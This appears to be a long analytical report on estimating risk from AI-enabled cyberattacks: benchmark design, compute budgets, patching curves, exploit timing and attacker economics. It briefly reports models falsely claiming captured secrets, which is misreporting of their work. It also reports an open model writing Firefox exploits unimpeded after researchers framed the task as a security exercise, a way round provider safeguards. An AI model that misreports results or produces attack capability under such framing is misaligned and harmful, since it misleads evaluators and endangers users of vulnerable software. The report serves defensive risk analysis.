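Testers connect a model to a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands, stores its notes and gives it access to tools. If the tools are poor, the score understates what a well-equipped attacker could do with the model. In the 300-server study, Luo and colleagues traced most of the strongest models' failures to weak or misused tools rather than poor reasoning. Good tools can also supply much of the attack. Gemini 3 Pro Preview exploited a flaw that became public three months after the model's training data ended, because its toolkit included a ready-made exploit and the model matched it to the flaw.

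*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated hacking systems, found that a larger toolkit did not amount to greater ability, and that general coding agents with simple instructions were often competitive. Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, therefore want evaluators to test the same model in a plain agent before crediting a specialised scaffold with any gain. This comparison also helps risk analysts, because the plain agent's score is a better guide to what an amateur could achieve, unless the specialised scaffold is public and easy to use.

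Low computing budgets bias scores downwards, sometimes to zero. According to the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the 32-step range with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million tokens, Mythos Preview would therefore have scored 0 out of 10. With a limit of 100 million, it scored 3 out of 10, and its newer version scored 6.

The AI Security Institute also has a large set of shorter hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, its joint study with the testing company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of these tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The study illustrates this with a model that rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or a little over five points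 per doubling. Testing such a model only at 2 million tokens would understate its success rate at 50 million by a factor of six.

A tight token limit can also hide progress. The institute estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models can complete tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, they can complete tasks of about 14 hours at the same success rate. The institute found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

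The cost would stop few attackers. A full 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A tier-1 hobbyist with $1,000 could pay for 11 runs at $85 each. However, extra computing seems to help most when a model can check its own work, as it can by running an exploit. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seen in hacking may therefore not apply to biology.

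### Repeated tries

Some testers give the model one try at each task, while others count a task as solved if any of several tries succeeds. Epoch AI lists benchmarks with one, eight, twelve and sixteen tries. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each task on any one try, and the tries are independent, it would score about 5% with one try and 56% with sixteen.

Converting between these scores requires an assumption about correlation. Suppose a model has a 20% success rate and an attacker makes ten tries at each target (both numbers invented). If each try has an independent 20% chance, at least one of the ten succeeds 89% of the time. But the 20% might instead mean that a fifth of the targets always fall and the rest never do. In that case, ten tries are no better than one, and the answer stays at 20%. If half the targets are immune and the other half fall in 40% of tries, the result is about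 50%. The general formula is:

**share of targets that fall = average over targets of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

where *p* is the chance that a single try succeeds against a given target and *k* is the number of tries. If tries on the same target are independent, putting the overall success rate into the formula as *p* gives the highest possible answer. Any difference between targets lowers it.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* tested four models, each of which attacked the same target 100 times. Each model fully exploited the target in between 25 and 85 of its runs. Luck clearly plays a part, so another try can help, but results from a single target cannot show how many others would resist every try.

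In the 300-server study, a server counted as compromised if the model broke in at least once in three tries. The best result was 69.3%, on the servers with one secure program. The study doesn't report the success rate per try, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who gets only one. That rate could be anywhere from 23%, if the model broke into each compromised server exactly once, to 69%, if it broke into each of them all three times.

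Results on the servers are also correlated, because Luo and colleagues used only 30 distinct vulnerabilities, each on ten servers. MiniMax M2.1 broke into 27.3% of the 150 simpler servers, and they give an interval of 21% to 35%, which matches a calculation with 150 independent targets. If a model always broke into either all or none of the servers with the same vulnerability, there would be only 30 independent targets, and the same method would give about 15% to 45%. The true uncertainty is probably between the two, because models sometimes broke into one server and failed on another with the same vulnerability.

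### Steps in a chain

An estimate of attack success will be too high if it wrongly treats repeated tries as independent, and usually too low if it does the same with the steps of an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five steps and a model passes each one 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, the success rate is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the same 60% of attempts pass every step, the success rate is 60%.

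The steps could well be correlated in practice, because a company that neglects its updates may also have weak passwords and poor monitoring. Multiplying the steps' success rates still works if the rates are conditional, like those Anterola and colleagues use, although they acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages. Testing each skill separately does not provide conditional rates.

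A cyber range avoids part of the problem because it measures the whole chain. The problem returns when an analyst multiplies a range score by a separate estimate of the chance of getting in. In the earlier example, this multiplication gave 8.7%, but the correct figure is 14.5% if every company that lets the attacker in also has a network the model can take over.

Long attack chains can be hard even when success on one step is correlated with success on the others. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) cites CAIBench, a 2025 benchmark on which models scored about 70% on security questions but only 20% to 40% in multi-step scenarios. A test of knowledge or of one skill is therefore a poor substitute for a test of the whole attack.

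### Defenders and the cost of being noticed

Most published cyber ranges have no active defenders, which biases scores upwards. The AI Security Institute says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because the range The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) argues that static ranges are becoming easier for AI agents.

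Small risks of detection add up over a long attack. Suppose each of 32 steps carries a 2% chance that defenders notice and remove the attacker. About 52% of attacks would escape notice, so a 60% success rate on an undefended range would fall to 31%. The 2% is invented, and a real figure would depend on whether defenders read the alerts and how fast they respond. An attack that takes five hours gives them much less time to respond than one that takes several days.

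Detection also limits repeated tries. In the earlier example, at least one of ten independent tries at 20% succeeded 89% of the time. If defenders have a 50% chance of shutting the attacker out after each failure, the figure drops to 33%. Being shut out of one small firm may not matter to a criminal who attacks thousands, but it matters a great deal to a spy with a single target, so the same test score needs a larger correction for the spy.

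A model attacking an undefended range has no incentive to avoid detection. If it had to avoid alerts, it might succeed less often, but it might also trigger fewer of them than its test runs suggest. Testers would have to add that incentive, then measure both success and detection.

### Evidence from working systems

Some of these gaps disappear when testers use a real system. In a two-week trial, AI Security Institute staff used several leading models to look for security mistakes in a staging copy of the institute's research platform, which is used to test changes before release. They found and fixed several real problems, but they were defenders with permission to look. The trial shows that the models can find real problems, but it gives no success rate because nobody knew how many mistakes there were to find.

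Models can be compared with human testers even without a complete list of flaws. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part in Project Glasswing, said leading models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses) in under three weeks, which is at least 17 times as fast. However, this is a company's estimate of effort, not a controlled trial in which people and models attacked the same network under the same rules. It also does not show what share of the flaws an outside attacker could have used.

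Reports of real attacks help an analyst choose test conditions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen attackers use AI noticeably more often since September, as Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers combine widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, and none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. For these attackers, a test of an open model with a public scaffold on a poorly defended network is more relevant than Astra's result on Zero Energy. On the 32-step range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. That range has no defenders, but this is less of a flaw when the victims are organisations that neglect basic security.

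### What a score report must state

The AI Security Institute asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped too early. A risk estimate needs more than that. A usable report states:

- the exact version of the model and whether its safeguards were on, since two versions of Mythos Preview scored 3 and 6 out of 10 under the same name;
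- what the testers told the model about the target, and what access it had at the start;
- the tools and scaffold, with a result for the same model in a plain agent;
- the budget per try, and the success rate at several budgets, including whether it was still rising at the highest one;
- the number of tries and successes for each task, as well as the share of tasks solved at least once;
- how many distinct vulnerabilities and networks the tasks contain;
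- for a multi-step attack, how many runs reached each step and how many of those passed it;
- which defences were active, whether anyone responded to alerts, and how many runs set them off;
- what counted as success and how the testers checked it, because *Hackers or Hallucinators?* found that models often report secret strings they never captured.

If a report leaves out the results for each try or step, an analyst can still calculate the two extremes, as in the examples with ten tries and five steps, and make an estimate from each. This doesn't work for missing information about defenders, so the analyst then has to restrict the estimate to undefended systems or state an assumed detection rate.

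## How many systems are reachable and unpatched

Exposure on a given day is the product of four numbers:

**exposed systems on day t = installations × share running an affected version × share of those within reach × share still unpatched on day t**

Suppose a program has 100,000 installations. Half run the affected version, and an attacker can reach 20% of those over the internet, which leaves 10,000 exposed systems on the day the patch comes out. The rest of this section uses these invented numbers. In practice, the first three figures come mainly from internet scans and vendors' records. The share of systems still unpatched after that day depends on how fast people install the patch.

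### Counting systems by scanning the internet

Shodan and Censys are commercial search engines for devices on the internet. They send requests to huge numbers of addresses and record the responses. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, runs similar scans and sends network operators free reports on the vulnerable systems it finds. For some tests in its *CRITICAL: Vulnerable HTTP Report*, Shadowserver scans every address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems. IPv6, the newer system, has too many addresses to scan in full.

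A scanner usually identifies a program's version from the text of its reply and checks it against a list of affected versions. This method can miss vulnerable servers and flag safe ones. Shadowserver flags some Zimbra email servers as vulnerable solely because their software was built before 26 July 2022, and warns that some may be false positives. Some Linux distributions add security fixes to old versions without changing the version number, so a patched server can look vulnerable. For some flaws, scanners can instead send a harmless test request, which gives better evidence.

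Other servers don't report their version. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* follows two severe flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites according to *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), and readers can choose whether its counts include servers of unknown version. Suppose a scan finds 45,000 servers on an affected version, 25,000 on a fixed version and 30,000 whose version is unknown. Between 45,000 and 75,000 servers are then affected. If the same share of the unknown group is affected as of the rest, the total is about 64,000, but it could be lower because administrators who hide version numbers may also patch more promptly.

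Old records can distort a count even more. Censys checked several scanning services against an independent scan and found that 92% of its own results were still online, compared with 10% (ZoomEye) to 68% for its competitors. At those rates, 100,000 records could represent anywhere from 10,000 to 92,000 live services. Censys has an interest in this comparison, but anyone can repeat the basic check by contacting a random sample of the listed addresses.

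Four other problems affect most scans:

| Problem | Effect on the estimate | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers run decoys that imitate vulnerable systems | Too many systems | Remove addresses that show implausible mixtures of software |
| Systems inside company networks don't answer | Too few systems, if the attacker can get inside | Add vendors' licence or update data |
| One organisation has many addresses | Too many victims | Group the addresses by owner |
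| Many systems share one address | Too few systems | Use data from vendors and hosting companies |

The second problem can matter more than all the others. In the invented example, the scan misses 40,000 vulnerable installations that sit behind company firewalls. A criminal who attacks directly from the internet can't reach them, but one who has already entered a company's network through phishing may be able to. The share of vulnerable installations within reach therefore depends on the type of attack.

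### Patching as a survival curve

In medicine, a survival curve shows what share of patients is still alive at each point after treatment. The same kind of curve can show what share of systems is still unpatched on each day after a fix comes out. The simplest version assumes a constant half-life, the time in which owners patch half of the remaining systems:

**share unpatched after t days = 0.5^(t ÷ half-life)**

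If the number of exposed systems halves every 30 days, 8,909 of the original 10,000 are still exposed on day 5, 5,000 on day 30 and 1,250 on day 90.

Exploits have long come out before most vulnerable computers are patched. In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa, Johnson and colleagues studied 1,593 flaws in ten popular desktop programs. For the median flaw, at most 14% of vulnerable computers had the patch by the time an exploit came out.

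Real patching curves also tend to flatten. When attackers were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers in March 2021, Microsoft counted nearly 400,000 servers on 1 March, the day before it released emergency patches. Slightly more than 100,000 were still vulnerable on 9 March, and about 82,000 on 12 March. The number halved roughly every four days until 9 March, but at the pace of the next three days, halving would have taken about ten days. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted about 60,000 vulnerable servers on 12 March.

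The share of unpatched systems falls more slowly over time because careful owners patch first, so the remaining systems mostly belong to slower owners. Analysts can account for this by giving fast and slow patchers separate half-lives. If half the systems have a half-life of 7 days and half have one of 200 days (both invented), 41% are unpatched after 60 days. A single half-life fitted to the first week would predict 7%. Some systems never get a fix. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the PHP project released fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5 but not for 8.1 or older, and that many servers run outdated versions.

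Published patching speeds vary widely. Censys cites research finding that severe vulnerabilities generally take more than 200 days to patch. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, is much faster. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, reports that Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart only on day 11. If every device installed the patch as soon as Autopatch offered it, the unpatched share would have a half-life of about two days. But a device can keep running the vulnerable code until it restarts, so two days is too optimistic.

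Analysts should also check whether a patching time is a half-life, a median or a mean. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, plot two decades of patching speeds and warn that the line mixes all three, drawn from different populations. With a constant half-life of 30 days, the mean time to patch is 43 days, so confusing the two would change an estimate by 44%.

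### Time from disclosure to exploitation

Unpatched systems are at risk once an attacker has a working exploit. Attackers used to need weeks to get one. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, which Xiao and colleagues cite, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities each took attackers a month or more to exploit.

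Mandiant has since reported much shorter times. According to Ezra and Zhang's summary, the average time from disclosure to attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 in 2021–22 and 5 in 2023. The average attack came one day before disclosure in 2024 and seven days before in 2025.

The average can be negative even when most attacks come after disclosure. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after disclosure and a tenth 97 days before it, the average is also minus seven days. To estimate n-day risk, the analyst should remove the zero-days and use the times for the other flaws. The series also includes only exploited flaws, which Ezra and Zhang estimate are about 6% of all published vulnerabilities. They also point out that, before AI agents existed, professional attackers were already exploiting flaws ahead of their patches, so AI can't explain the whole decline.

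Cases from 2026 show how soon attacks can begin. Digital Today reports attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after disclosure, and on Marimo, another program, after less than 10 hours. The PaperCut campaign used two flaws that had been public for four days. The first PHP2Shell attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patches.

Attempted attacks do not always succeed, however. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 addresses that sent PHP2Shell requests in the first five days, but no public exploit yet worked reliably on a default PHP installation. As of 26 October, there was no mass exploitation. An analyst who dated the exploit from the first attempt would have set the date too early for most servers.

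To measure how much AI can shorten the work of writing an exploit, Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. It produced working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, released the version containing the fix for that first flaw 18 days later. The tests used the engine alone, without the rest of the browser and its protections. Mythos Preview also exploited eight of 21 flaws in the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. The slowest of these took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Those eight exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the computer, so a count of systems reachable from the internet would not show how many are exposed to them.

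Vendors' forecasts of exploitation may also need adjusting. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, and it built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". An analyst who excludes flaws with low ratings may therefore miss some that AI makes exploitable.

Attackers who have a working exploit still have to deliver it. Halstead and Righetti recount that hackers leaked the US National Security Agency's exploits in April 2017, and that the worms WannaCry and NotPetya used them within two months. The attackers needed weeks even though the hardest part, writing the exploits, was already done. AI may now speed up the later steps too, but the time it takes to write an exploit is only the minimum time to an attack.

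### What an earlier exploit adds

Installation-days measure both how many systems are at risk and for how long. One system that stays vulnerable for ten days after an exploit exists counts as ten. With a constant half-life, the total is:

**installation-days at risk = systems unpatched when the exploit is ready × half-life ÷ 0.693**

In the invented example, 8,909 systems are still exposed when an exploit is ready on day 5, for a total of about 386,000 installation-days of exposure. If the exploit is ready on day 35 instead, 4,454 systems remain and the total is about 193,000. The earlier exploit doubles the exposure because the number of exposed systems halves every 30 days.

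The same 30-day speed-up has very different effects at other patching speeds:

| Half-life | Exploit on day 5 | Exploit on day 35 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 62,000 | 3,200 | About 20 times |
| 30 days | 386,000 | 193,000 | 2 times |
| 200 days | 2.84 million | 2.56 million | 11% |

Faster exploit writing removes most of the protection that fast patchers had. Slow patchers had little protection to lose, but their exposure is still by far the largest and grows the most in absolute terms. Exploits that take little effort to write also let attackers use flaws that nobody would previously have bothered with, and this threatens slow patchers more than the faster writing does.

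These totals count exposure until every system is patched. If the estimate covers only the first 90 days, they fall to about 331,000 and 139,000, and the earlier exploit multiplies exposure by 2.4 instead of 2.

The calculation also assumes that owners patch at the same rate whether or not attacks are under way. For past flaws, Censys found that owners upgraded almost immediately after the Log4j disclosure, waited for widespread attacks before upgrading GitLab, and often took Confluence servers off the internet. If an earlier exploit prompts earlier patching, as in the GitLab case, the formula overstates the increase.

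### When 35% means all or nothing

Suppose a model has a 35% chance, based on the evidence, of producing a working exploit for this flaw by day 5. All 8,909 systems run the same software, so an exploit would probably work on nearly all of them, and without one, none is exploitable. Multiplying 8,909 by 35% gives an expected 3,118 exploitable systems, but the actual number will almost certainly be different.

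The confusion arises because the 35% is a probability per vulnerability, while the 8,909 is a number of systems. If each system had its own independent 35% chance of being compromised, the number of victims would nearly always be between 3,000 and 3,250. An insurer that can absorb 5,000 claims would be safe in that case, but it faces a 35% chance of ruin if the flaw compromises either every system or none.

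The expected value is still useful for a long list of flaws, because the successes and failures partly cancel out. With 100 independent flaws like this one, the total would typically fall within about 14% of its expected value. But a single new model can make many exploits possible at once, so the flaws are not fully independent and the true spread is wider.

PHP2Shell falls between the two extremes. CrowdSec found no exploit that worked reliably on a default installation, but two days later *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls. An exploit may work on one product that contains PHP and fail on others. An analyst can account for this by grouping systems with the same configuration and assuming that the exploit works on either all or none of the systems in each group.

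### The Firefox experiment

A patch gap can begin before users have anything to install. Mozilla publishes the source code of its fixes before it ships the version of Firefox that contains them. Until that release, every user of the current version is vulnerable, even those who install updates immediately, so the survival curve stays at 100%.

Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could take advantage of this, as Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*. They used GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. For each of six Firefox releases, the model had a few simple tools and only the information public on the release date. It had to work out for itself which changes fixed security flaws, whereas Xiao and colleagues had given Mythos Preview the relevant fix. A run could last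 up to 48 hours and succeeded if the model built a web page that took a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor doing anything but opening the page.

According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions tested (156.0, 157.0, 158.0 and the 0.1 update to each). The fastest run took 12 hours. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 in computing, but the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. No provider's safeguards stopped the model. Ament and colleagues had described the task as a security exercise, which a real attacker could also do.

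The six versions were current for 40 days in total, from 17 September to 26 October, or about a week each. An attacker who started on each release day and needed 48 hours every time would have had a working exploit for the current version for about 70% of that period, or over 90% if each exploit took 12 hours. Once the attacker had a working set-up, the computing would have cost about $6,000.

Six successes in a row are strong evidence about those versions, but they are not six independent tests. All the attacks on the most recent versions also needed the same unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found by itself. The result therefore partly reflects its ability to find zero-days as well as to use published fixes. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues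 consider this weak evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

A browser doesn't wait for connections as a server does, so an attacker has to get people to open a malicious page. The exposure is therefore the number of Firefox users who open the page before they update, not the browser's total of about 200 million users. If the page drew 5,000 new Firefox users a day for the five days before an update (invented numbers), at most 25,000 people would be exposed. An attacker who controls a popular website could expose many more.

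### Faster discovery and patching by defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An estimate that counts only attackers' gains will therefore be too high. But each fix also shows attackers where a flaw was, which turns a potential zero-day into an n-day, so the risk falls only to the extent that patches reach users before exploits do.

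AI is less dependable at writing the fixes. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities. Both models rarely repaired a vulnerability completely without changing the program's other behaviour. Often they closed only some of the routes to the flaw. Six difficult cases can't show how well AI repairs ordinary bugs, but they are a reason not to count every AI-written patch as a fix.

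Halstead and Righetti asked their survey respondents about giving vetted defenders a powerful model four months before its open-weight release. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought this would reduce the risk from worms, but several respondents doubted that four months was enough. Whether it is enough depends heavily on patching speed. If fixes were available on the first day, 6% of systems with a 30-day patching half-life would still be vulnerable after 120 days, compared with 66% of those with a 200-day half-life. Defenders had about four months in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues describe as having similarly strong abilities, followed in August.

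Installing patches is usually the slowest step, and AI has done least to speed it up. Companies test patches to make sure they won't crash anything, and many patches require downtime, as Axios notes. Hospitals and factories may have to wait for a scheduled maintenance period. Makers of medical and industrial devices often control the software, so the owner can't update it alone. Router and phone updates often take weeks or months to arrive, and Epoch AI is especially worried about those devices, according to KIberblick.

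Browsers are an exception, because they update themselves and much of the delay comes before the release. For the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait between a fix becoming visible and its release was 19 days. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. Suppose an exploit is ready one day after a fix becomes visible, 10,000 installations are exposed, and the number still unpatched halves every 5 days after release. Cutting the wait from 19 days to 7 then reduces the installation-days at risk by nearly half, from about 252,000 to 132,000. If the number unpatched halves only every 200 days, the same change reduces them by only 4%. Faster releases don't help devices whose makers have stopped issuing updates. Their exposure falls only when owners replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

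## What attacks cost and how attackers choose targets

Attackers never touch most of the systems they could exploit. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that the internet's two billion users (his figure) would outnumber even two million cybercriminals a thousand to one. Attackers also ignore most known flaws. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite research finding that web attacks used only about 100 of 50,000 published vulnerabilities. To estimate the number of attacks from a count of exposed systems, an analyst needs a rule for which systems are worth attacking.

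### The break-even rule

A criminal who wants money has two kinds of cost. Making the exploit is a fixed cost, which stays the same however many systems the criminal attacks with it. Each target then adds a cost of its own, for instance for servers and for turning access into money. The attack pays only if the number of targets is above a certain level:

**break-even number of targets = cost of the exploit ÷ (average return per target − cost per target)**

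Suppose an attacker earns an average of $25 per target and spends $2 attacking each one (invented numbers). That leaves $23 per target to cover the cost of the exploit, so a $50,000 exploit is profitable only above about 2,170 targets, and a $1,000 exploit only above about 43. The $25 average includes targets where the attack fails, so it could mean that 1% of targets lose $2,500 each and the rest lose nothing.

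Cheaper exploits therefore bring rarely used software into the target population. If a program has 500 exposed installations, the attacker would lose $38,500 with a $50,000 exploit but make $10,500 with a $1,000 one. Suppose a market has 10 programs with 100,000 exposed installations each, 100 with 10,000, 1,000 with 1,000 and 10,000 with 100. At $50,000 per exploit, only the 110 most common programs are worth attacking, with 2 million installations in total. At $1,000, all 11,110 programs are worth attacking, with 4 million installations, so the number of programs rises about a hundredfold while installations only double. An analyst who weights test results by last year's exploited products would miss nearly all the new targets, because attackers chose those products at last year's exploit costs.

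A cheaper exploit doesn't make an attack profitable if the attacker loses money on each target. If the average return were $1.50 per target instead of $25, the attacker would lose 50 cents on each one even if the exploit were free. To make the attack profitable, AI would have to lower the cost per target or raise the return.

The fixed cost should include preparation and failures. For example, the computing for each Firefox exploit cost roughly $1,000, but the whole project cost over $100,000. Attackers also have to pay before they earn anything, so a tier-1 hobbyist with $1,000 can't fund a $50,000 exploit, however profitable it would be.

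### Attacks that don't pay at scale

Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses the same reasoning to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year despite careless security. Someone who attacks millions of people needs a method that makes money on average, and can't look for each person's weakest defence, although security advice often assumes that attackers will. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

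Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost, as with spam and worms. Phishing messages based on research into each victim are not scalable, because the cost grows in proportion to the number of victims. Language models can now do much of the research and writing for these messages, so some attacks he classed as non-scalable may now be scalable.

Attackers who choose their victims also have to find people worth attacking. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim, and the attacker has to succeed with 1 in 20 of those attacked to make money. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* shows that the attacker then needs some visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, by Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women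 with breast cancer as among those without. The paper concludes that such attackers need victims' wealth to be both visible and concentrated in a few people.

Even a successful break-in may earn little. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to move the money on before the bank notices. Herley reports that criminals could sell compromised computers for about $100 to $180 per thousand. At those prices, a $50,000 exploit would have to compromise roughly 280,000 to 500,000 computers to pay for itself, even if attacking each one cost nothing. The prices are old, and ransomware has since given criminals a more direct way to make money from access. But a benchmark that ends when the model gains control of a system provides no evidence about whether an attacker could profit from that control.

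### The work-averse attacker

Allodi and colleagues ask when an attacker who already has a working exploit will pay for another. In their model, the old exploit reaches fewer systems over time as owners patch, and the attacker invests in a new one only when the old one no longer earns enough. The return on a new exploit depends mainly on how many systems it reaches that the old one doesn't.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker can already break into all 10,000 exposed installations of one version of a program. A second flaw in the same version adds no systems, so even a $1,000 exploit for it would be a waste of money. A flaw in another version with 3,000 installations would add $69,000 at $23 per installation, enough to justify a $50,000 exploit. An analyst who adds up the exposure from every flaw in the same version would count the same systems several times.

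The model predicts that mass attackers will use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Allodi and colleagues tested this on Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, some followed for up to three years. In all four categories of software, repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common. A follow-up attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), similarly found that attackers used an exploit for two years before replacing it.

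These records date from 2013 or earlier, and the model depends on exploits being expensive to make. As the cost of a new exploit approaches zero, attackers in the model have no reason to wait and may use even flaws that let them reach few additional systems. AI is making exploits cheaper to produce. The model also excludes spies and other attackers who pursue a few valuable targets.

Some recent evidence still fits the model. Sanabria wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (September 2026) that he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days, probably because years-old flaws still work well for opportunistic attackers. He expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can carry out a whole attack. He also criticises the Cyber Weapon Index, a benchmark from the consulting firm Booz Allen, for leaving out costs, since even a five-figure bill might discourage attackers.

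### Where AI could cut costs most

An attack has several stages, and AI may make some much cheaper than others. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, argue that the main risk from AI is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to require a lot of time or skill. They propose to track costs as economists track inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks:

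1. Choose the attacks. Their basket has seven types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, and draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber attacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most.
3. Test how far a model reduces the time, skill or money that those stages require.
4. Combine the savings into a "cost differential score" for the model.

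For the second step, ten of Google's security experts estimated how many working days a typical colleague would need to repeat 13 major attacks, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry, without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage of an attack as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage | Attacks with a bottleneck here, out of 13 | Average share of cost |
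|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing malicious code and tools) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

These shares limit how much AI can save by improving a single stage. If the $50,000 in the earlier example covered all seven stages, making weaponization free would cut the cost to about $32,000 and lower the break-even point from about 2,170 targets to 1,390. Cutting the cost to $1,000, or 2% of the original, would require savings in every stage, because even the smallest, installation, accounts for 3%.

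The shares come from famous attacks with exceptionally high impact, so they may not apply to ordinary crime. A single case can also dominate an average, as the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign does for actions on objectives, where the average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500 without it. Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, now far out of date, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. They report success rates by skill and a heat map of possible savings, but no dollar figures, so their results can't yet be used in the break-even formula.

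### Smart contracts

Researchers have measured the attacker's return in dollars for one kind of software, the smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers cryptocurrency without human approval. Its transactions and balance are public, and a flaw may let an attacker withdraw the money directly, without having to sell stolen passwords or files. Researchers can copy the blockchain as it stood on a given day, let an AI agent attack the copy and count the money it takes. This single simulation covers the number of installations, the chance of success and the return, which an analyst would have to estimate from separate sources for ordinary software.

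Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, built the benchmark SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together exploited 207 of them and took $550.1 million in simulation. This figure isn't evidence that such attacks would be profitable, because the researchers chose contracts they knew to be vulnerable. A real attacker would also have to pay to search contracts that turn out to be safe.

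To include that cost, in October 2025 they ran agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5 found two new flaws worth $3,694, and running it on all the contracts cost $3,476. Per contract, it returned $1.30 and cost $1.22, a profit of about 8 cents.

The profit is very uncertain because the scan had only two successes. The exact 95% interval for the expected number of successes in such a scan runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. At the average of $1,847 per success, the expected return could be from about $450 to $13,300. The $3,476 cost covers only computing, not the work of building the agent. However, the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about two-thirds over four generations of Claude models. At a third of the cost, the same scan would have made a profit of about $2,500.

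*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 200 past attacks. It scored each model by the share of the original attacker's profit that the model took, capped at 100% per attack.

| Model | Average share of original profit | Total taken in simulation | Computing cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | $57.4 million | $2.39 |
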